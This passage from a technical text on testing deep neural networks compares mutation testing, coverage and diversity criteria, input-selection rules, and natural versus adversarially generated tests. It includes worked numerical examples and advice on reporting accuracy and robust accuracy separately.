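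Ahmed and colleagues found a drawback to this shortcut in their own study, which compared mutants with real faults from four public collections using two measures. Coupling is the extent to which inputs that kill a mutant also reveal the real fault. Similarity is the overlap between the two sets of inputs, relative to all inputs in either set. As a simplified example, suppose 100 inputs kill a mutant, 200 reveal the real fault, and 80 do both. Coupling is 80 / 100 = 0.80, while similarity is 80 / 220 = 0.36, because 220 different inputs do at least one of the two. The study itself used each input's probability of revealing the fault over repeated trainings.

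Mutants made before training, as DeepCrime's are, had significantly higher coupling and similarity than those made after training, so they are the better substitute for real faults when a tester has the resources to use them. But each DeepCrime mutant contains only one kind of fault, whereas real programs often contain several. Real faults would avoid this problem, but they are hard to obtain. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to reproduce faults from curated collections, which succeeded for only 52% of them.

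*DeepMetis* offers a way to combine nested test suites with seeded faults. It generates inputs to kill mutants that the existing test set misses, and adding these inputs to the set can produce a larger suite with measurably better fault detection. A study of coverage criteria should then score the larger suite on different mutants, because the added inputs were generated to kill the first group.

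### Running many criteria with ADEPT

Comparing criteria takes a lot of work when each has its own software and data format. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs many criteria through one command-line interface. The tool supports NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC and a version of neuron coverage based on the most active neurons in each layer. It also measures surprise, coverage of combinations of input features, and coverage of decision boundaries.

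ADEPT calculates mutation scores for faults inserted before or after training. It stores results such as neuron ranges and mutants, so a tester can score several suites without repeating all the preparation. Each run produces a report with the score, the main settings and the time taken.

The tool Kao and colleagues describe does not support NLC, though developers can add new criteria as modules. It works with networks built in Keras, so testing the PyTorch networks from Kim and colleagues' study would require converting or rebuilding them. Kao and colleagues do not rank the criteria.

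Settings can differ even when the interface is shared. For example, ADEPT lets users choose how much of the training data it uses to record neuron ranges. A smaller sample can only give the same or narrower ranges, which may raise NBC for an unchanged suite. Comparisons between suites should therefore keep this setting and the chosen layers the same.

Mutation scores also need a stated denominator. ADEPT divides the number of killed mutants by the number generated. DeepCrime counts only mutants that the training data kill. If the training data kill 80 of 100 mutants and the test suite kills 44, including 40 of those 80, ADEPT's formula gives 44% and DeepCrime's gives 50%.

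## Comparing attack-generated and natural tests of a network

Natural and attack-generated tests answer different questions about a network, even when they use the same images. Accuracy on natural inputs estimates how often the network will be right in use, provided the inputs resemble those it will meet. An attack estimates how many seeds have an error close by. For an input x with correct label y, drawn from the inputs expected in use, the two error rates of a network f are:

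natural error = probability that f(x) ≠ y

error under attack = probability that f(x + δ) ≠ y for at least one δ of size at most ε

The second rate cannot be lower than the first on the same inputs, because δ may be zero. Beyond that, neither rate determines the other. Suppose a network's possible inputs are 1,000 positions on a line, all equally common, and an attack can move an input by up to 50 positions without changing its correct label. The result then depends on where the errors lie:

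| Positions the network gets wrong | Natural error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, evenly spaced (50, 150 and so on to 950) | 1% | 100% |
| Ten, side by side (991 to 1,000) | 1% | 6% |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The first two networks have the same natural error but very different results under attack. The first and third have the same result under attack, although the first is nearly always right in ordinary use and the third is always wrong. The first row also resembles the early explanation of adversarial examples as very rare inputs that lie close to almost every test image.

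In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl compare natural tests to functional testing, which checks that software does its job, and attack-generated tests to penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. Confusing a mule with a donkey is an ordinary error of generalisation, a different problem from mistaking a donkey for a cat after someone has altered the pixels. They class errors caused by sensor noise and changes in brightness as ordinary, because these conditions occur in normal use at some natural frequency. They also observe that many papers on testing treated robustness to attacks as the goal without examining whether it is related to performance when nobody is attacking.

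### Choosing between two networks

Suppose network A classifies 96% of natural inputs correctly but only 2% under PGD, while network B scores 88% and 60%. (All four figures are invented.) If attackers alter a fraction p of the inputs, the expected accuracies in per cent are:

A: 96(1 − p) + 2p = 96 − 94p

B: 88(1 − p) + 60p = 88 − 28p

The two are equal when 66p = 8, which gives a p of about 12.1%.

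| Share of inputs attacked | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| 5% | 91.3% | 86.6% |
| 12.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| 20% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| 50% | 49.0% | 74.0% |

Real networks can present a similar choice. Redgrave and Czajka's ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 93.6% accurate on unaltered images and 5.6% accurate under attack at 2/255, while their PGD-trained network was 83.9% and 76.0% accurate. By the same calculation, the PGD-trained network is better once attackers alter more than 12.1% of the inputs. At 8/255 the threshold rises to 17.6%, because the PGD-trained network also loses much of its accuracy at that limit.

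The threshold depends on the attack used, because accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If a stronger attack reduced network B's figure from 60% to 40% while leaving A's at 2%, B would be expected to make fewer errors than A only if p exceeded 17.4%. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, B has the lower expected harm once p exceeds about 1.4%.

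In practice, p is hard to know and may depend on the network. Attackers who discover that A is easy to fool have a reason to attack it more often. But a PGD test assumes that attackers can compute gradients from the network's weights, and those without that access may succeed less often. If outsiders cannot alter a network's inputs, as when it sorts parts inside a closed factory, p is close to zero and A is the better choice.

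### Attacks and natural shifts

If networks that withstand attacks also perform better when their inputs change naturally, testers could still use attack results to predict how well a network will handle such changes. A distribution shift is a difference between a network's training data and the inputs it later receives, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares natural shifts with synthetic ones, which researchers make by altering images. Robustness to synthetic shifts often differed from robustness to natural shifts. Training on more data was the main measure that helped across natural shifts. Robustness to attacks helped in some cases where a network had to give consistent answers to similar-looking images, such as neighbouring video frames. This exception is plausible because an attack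 also tests whether the answer stays the same when the image barely changes.

The paper also discusses research in which robustness to attacks improved "effective robustness" on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Effective robustness is how far a network's accuracy on shifted images exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict. If networks with 75% ordinary accuracy typically score 63% on a shifted set, one that scores 66% has an effective robustness of 3 points. Without this correction, a network could seem to handle the shift well merely because it is a better classifier overall.

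More recent figures show how far apart the results can be for a single network. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, built test sets that were half original data and half shifted data, and reported each network's accuracy on the mixture. If the original half is typical, the accuracy on the shifted half is twice the mixed figure minus the original accuracy. For a digit network with 98.68% on original images and 92.76% on a mixture with digits from another collection, this gives 86.8%. The table applies the same calculation to three networks:

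| Network | Original data | Corrupted | Another natural source | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 98.7% | 85.5% | 86.8% | 1.4% |
| DeepDrebin, Android malware | 99.2% | – | 69.7% | 15.3% |
| Transformer, film reviews | 87.6% | 62.4% | 70.2% | about 0% |

For digits and malware, the attacked data came in equal parts from FGSM, Kurakin and colleagues' iterated attack, and PGD. For reviews, it came from attacks that replace words. All three networks failed on most attacked inputs but handled most inputs from a new natural source correctly. The malware network did best under attack and worst, by a small margin, on the new source. Three networks with different tasks cannot establish a correlation, but forecasts based on the attack results would have been far too pessimistic. Where the table includes results on corrupted data, they are much closer to the natural results, so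 common corruptions such as blur and noise may be a better substitute when a tester has no naturally shifted data.

Some natural collections are hard by design. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that its creators chose because a standard ImageNet network misclassified them. Byun and colleagues call such inputs natural adversarial examples. They avoid the objection that pixel-level attacks are unrealistic, but because they were chosen for being misclassified, the error rate on them doesn't show how often a network fails in ordinary use. The selection also penalises networks that resemble the one used to make it. A low score on ImageNet-A is therefore evidence that a network has certain weaknesses, but the tester needs another sample to find out how often they matter.

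### Labels, rare failures and expected use

Attacks are useful in practice mostly because they reduce manual labelling. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) note in *DeepGini* that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. An attack-generated input can keep the label of the input it was made from, so people need to check only a sample of the results. An attack also searches for failures directly, while natural sampling finds them only by chance. If a type of failure occurs once in 10,000 inputs, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. The tester would need about 30,000 labelled inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one example.

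An attack searches only inputs close to its seeds. A change of at most 8/255 per pixel cannot add a trailer like the one in the Tesla accident to an image of an empty road. An attack can show how easily a network can be made to miss a trailer that is already in the image. To learn how the network handles a scene missing from the test set, someone has to collect or create that scene.

Testers can reduce the shortage of rare cases by collecting more of them than they expect in use and then weighting the results. Here is an invented example for a road-sign classifier:

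| Condition | Share of expected use | Share of test set | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 40% | 2% |
| Rain | 9% | 40% | 10% |
| Snow | 1% | 20% | 40% |

The error rate over the whole test set is 12.8%, but this figure describes a place where it snows one day in five. Weighted by expected use, the error rate is

0.90 × 2% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 40% = 3.1%

The extra snow images are still useful because they make the snow result more precise. A test set of 1,000 images in the expected proportions would contain only ten snow images, and the 95% margin of error for the snow result would be about 30 percentage points either way. With 200 snow images, the margin is about 7 points.

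The same weights apply to an attack. If a tester draws seeds equally from daylight, rain and snow, the average robust accuracy gives snow a third of the weight, even if snow is rare. Weighting the seeds corrects this, but the result still measures the share of seeds with a reachable error, not how often errors will happen.

### Counting distinct faults

Failure counts are even harder to compare than error rates, because an attack can produce as many failures as the tester has time for. Suppose a tester attacks 100 seed images, ten of each digit, from 20 random starts each, and every run succeeds. The suite then contains 2,000 failures, but if the network classifies every attacked 3 as an 8, every attacked 4 as a 9 and so on, they amount to ten confusions. The perturbations may differ greatly, as in Mądry and colleagues' repeated PGD runs, and still exploit the same weakness.

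Repeated starts also add little statistical information about other seeds. If the attack always succeeds on 60 seeds and always fails on the other 40, the success rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of about 10 points. Treating the 2,000 runs as independent would wrongly shrink the margin to about 2 points.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) estimates the number of distinct faults in a network by grouping its errors. The method represents each misclassified image by 512 features from VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, along with the image's correct class and the class the tested network predicted. It then compresses this data and uses a clustering algorithm to find dense groups. Each group counts as one fault, and errors that fit no group are discarded. A digit-recognition network's 9,270 errors on its training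 and test images formed 85 groups.

To check that the groups were meaningful, they retrained two CIFAR-10 networks on the original training data plus 85% of the errors in one group, and repeated this for each of the ten largest groups. The original networks had misclassified all of these images, so their accuracy on them was zero. After retraining, average accuracy was 67% and 69% on the remaining errors from the same group, compared with 28% and 30% on errors from other groups. This gap supports the idea that errors in a group share a cause. The gains on other groups are harder to interpret, because a network trained a second time will correct some of its old errors by chance. Retraining on the original data alone would have shown how many errors are corrected this way.

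Zhang and colleagues used a similar method on a set of digit images, half of them altered by an attack. Several selection rules each chose between 50 and 200 images, for an average of 125. Random choice found 61 failures in about 11 groups. A rule using distance-based surprise, which compares distances to training examples, chose only images on which the network failed. Its 125 failures formed fewer than seven groups, so it revealed fewer apparent faults than random choice despite finding twice as many failures.

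Group counts for attacked images need some caution because both teams checked their clustering on errors from original data. An attacked image usually still looks like its seed, so features designed to describe image content may group failures by seed, whatever caused them. A tester can repeat the retraining check on the attacked images, and should at least report the numbers of seeds, groups, and pairs of correct and wrong classes.

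### Diversity and coverage in natural suites

A tester who can count faults can check whether a test suite's coverage or its variety predicts how many faults it will find. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this on natural images because most evidence for coverage criteria came from attack-generated inputs.

Their best measure of variety, geometric diversity, uses a matrix V with one row of image features per test:

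G = det(V Vᵀ)

G is the squared volume that the images' feature vectors span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), G is 1. If the second image instead has features (0.9, 0.1), close to those of the first, G falls to 0.01. Duplicates reduce G to zero, so the tester has to remove them first. The calculation needs only the images and a feature extractor, so the tester doesn't have to run the network under test.

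They drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, for each of six combinations of network and dataset. That gave 30 settings. In each they correlated the number of faults with two measures of variety and seven coverage criteria. The table counts the settings with a statistically significant positive correlation:

| Measure | Settings out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
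| Spread of image features (standard deviation) | 10 |
| *k*-multisection neuron coverage | 5 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 0 |

Geometric diversity was the only consistent predictor, but its correlations were mostly around 0.3, which leaves about 90% of the variation in the ranking unexplained. The networks were also weak for their tasks. The digit network with 85 groups of errors was 87.85% accurate, whereas Zhang and colleagues' version of the same design reached 98.68%. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated with the plain error rate, so the finding applies only to faults as the clustering defines them.

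A correlation among random suites does not guarantee that choosing the most diverse suite will help. When Zhang and colleagues selected inputs for geometric diversity, the suites revealed 2.7 groups of errors on average in classification tasks, the same as random selection. Their networks were mostly more accurate, so errors were scarcer, and an evenly spread selection will consist mostly of inputs the network gets right.

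*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* attributes the faults found in earlier coverage experiments to the attack-like search that generated the tests, and argues that high coverage probably contributed little. If so, coverage should lose most of its apparent value when the tests are natural images, as it did in Aghababaeyan and colleagues' data.

Byun and colleagues instead measure coverage of the input data. An encoder compresses each image to d numbers, and the tester cuts the range of each number into k sections that hold equal shares of the training data. Coverage is the share of the kᵈ combinations that the test suite reaches. With two numbers and ten sections each, a suite that reaches 72 of the 100 combinations has 72% coverage. A decoder can turn an empty combination into an image, so a person can see what kind of input is missing. In experiments on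 nine networks, this criterion produced suites closer to the expected mix of inputs than neuron-based criteria did, with little loss in the number of failures found. Testers cannot use it to find a missing scene if the encoder's training data lacks that scene too.

### Choosing which inputs to label

Unlabelled natural inputs are often plentiful, but labelling them is expensive. Selection rules are meant to pick the inputs most worth labelling by hand. They matter less for attack-generated suites, where each input takes the label of the original it was made from, although a tester could use them to choose which failures to inspect.

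Feng and colleagues' *DeepGini* ranks inputs by the network's uncertainty:

score = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i. In the earlier example of a handwritten 3, the original probabilities were 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, which give a score of 0.27. After the change that made the network answer 8, they were 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08, which give a score of 0.54. The person labelling the images would see the altered one first.

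Feng and colleagues measured how early the failures appeared in each ranking, on a scale where 1 means that every failure comes first, 0 means that every failure comes last, and random order averages 0.5. These are some of the results for LeNet-5:

| Ranking | Original digits | Original and attacked digits |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepGini* | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 0.658 | 0.503 |
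| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.385 | 0.307 |

The attacked digits came from four attacks, including CW but not PGD. Neuron coverage did worse than random order on both sets, partly because 22 of the 10,000 original images were enough to reach the highest coverage the whole set could achieve, after which coverage could not rank the rest.

The choice of attack affects how early *DeepGini* ranks an image. A CW image with κ = 0 lies near a tie between two classes, so its score is close to 0.5 or higher, and it ranks near the top. If PGD continues until the network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.99, the score drops to about 0.02, and the image ranks near the bottom.

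Natural errors can also be confident. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that rankings based on confidence leave such errors until late and waste effort on inputs that the network classifies correctly but with low confidence. Their method compares the final network with versions of it saved during training. If a saved version gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the final one gives 0.9 and 0.1, the difference counts as 0.3. The method prioritizes inputs with large average differences or a narrow lead for the most probable class. On their measure of early fault discovery, it improved on competing methods by 4.9% to 20.6% over the first 500 tests. It requires the saved versions, which a tester who receives only the finished network will not have.

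Zhang and colleagues compared 15 selection rules for three purposes: finding faults, estimating accuracy and choosing data for retraining. They used 13 networks and data with corrupted, attacked, natural, temporal and label shifts. A label shift changes how common each class is. The table gives averages over their 22 classification settings, again for an average of 125 selected inputs:

| Selection rule | Failures found | Groups of failures | Error in estimated accuracy, in points |
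|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Neuron coverage | 8.6 | 2.2 | 13.8 |
| Geometric diversity | 15.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| *DeepGini* | 59.1 | 6.9 | 35.9 |
| Distance-based surprise | 105.1 | 10.2 | 73.1 |

The selection rule that finds the most failures gives the worst estimate of accuracy. LeNet-5 classified 98.68% of the original digits correctly, but a tester who treated the surprise-based selection as representative would have estimated its accuracy at about 48%. An attack-generated suite has the same bias, since its inputs are included because they cause errors.

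The ranking of the selection rules changed little between kinds of shift. Surprise was usually best at finding classification failures, whether the data were natural, corrupted or attacked, and random selection was usually among the best for estimating accuracy. One of the few results in favour of neuron coverage came from a steering task, where the output is an angle. Suites selected for neuron coverage found 66 failures on average, compared with 38 for random suites, but this result comes from a single dataset under several kinds of shift.

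For retraining, the leading rules differed little, and the kind of data mattered more. Retraining on randomly selected inputs raised LeNet-5's accuracy by 38 points on the remaining half-attacked set, but by about one point on the remaining original digits. The 38-point gain came on images from the same attacks, so it is weak evidence about accuracy on natural inputs.

By recording each input's chance of selection, a tester can use one round of labelling both to find failures and to estimate the error rate fairly. Suppose 200 of 10,000 inputs look suspicious. The tester labels half of them and finds 60 errors, then labels 1 in 100 of the other 9,800 and finds one. Each error in the suspicious group counts as two and the other error counts as 100, so the estimate is 60 × 2 + 1 × 100 = 220 errors, or 2.2%. The margin of error is wide because the tester labelled so few inputs outside the suspicious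 group. Zhang and colleagues' formula uses the accuracy on the selected inputs as the estimate, which may be an unfair test of sampling rules designed for use with this weighting.

### Reporting the two results

A report should give the natural and attack results separately, each with its own denominator and margin of error. The table shows how this might look for network B, with invented details:

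| Entry | Natural tests | Attack-generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often is the network right in expected use? | For what share of seeds does the attack find no error within epsilon? |
| Inputs | 10,000 new images from the intended cameras | 1,000 seeds drawn at random from those images |
| Conditions | Shares of daylight, rain and snow, with any weights | Distance, pixel scale, epsilon and all attack settings |
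| Labels | Two people labelled every image | Copied from seeds; people rejected 6 of 100 sampled failures |
| Count | 8,800 correct, 1,200 wrong | 120 wrong before the attack, 280 broken by it, 600 still correct |
| Result | Accuracy 88.0% (87.4% to 88.6%) | Robust accuracy 60.0% (57.0% to 63.0%) |
| Apparent faults | 45 groups among 1,200 failures | 30 groups among 280 failures |
| Main limitation | Only 90 images of snow | Another attack may find more errors |

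The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which account for sampling error but not for weak attacks or wrong labels. If the sample of rejected failures is representative, about 17 of the 280 failures are invalid, and counting those seeds as passes would raise robust accuracy to 61.7%. The attack success rate is 31.8% over the 880 seeds that the network classified correctly before the attack. Any naturalness score for the attacked images belongs in the attack column, because looking realistic does not make them a random sample of expected use.

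The 600 attacked images that the network still classified correctly are also worth keeping, because they may be useful for checking later versions of the network. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, such images exposed about as many deliberately faulty networks as the natural test set did.

Averaging the two results would give network B a score of 74%, which is its expected accuracy if attackers alter half of all inputs. Most testers who average the results probably don't intend to assume that. If a decision requires one number, the report should state the assumed share of attacked inputs, explain where it came from, and show whether halving or doubling it changes which network is preferred.
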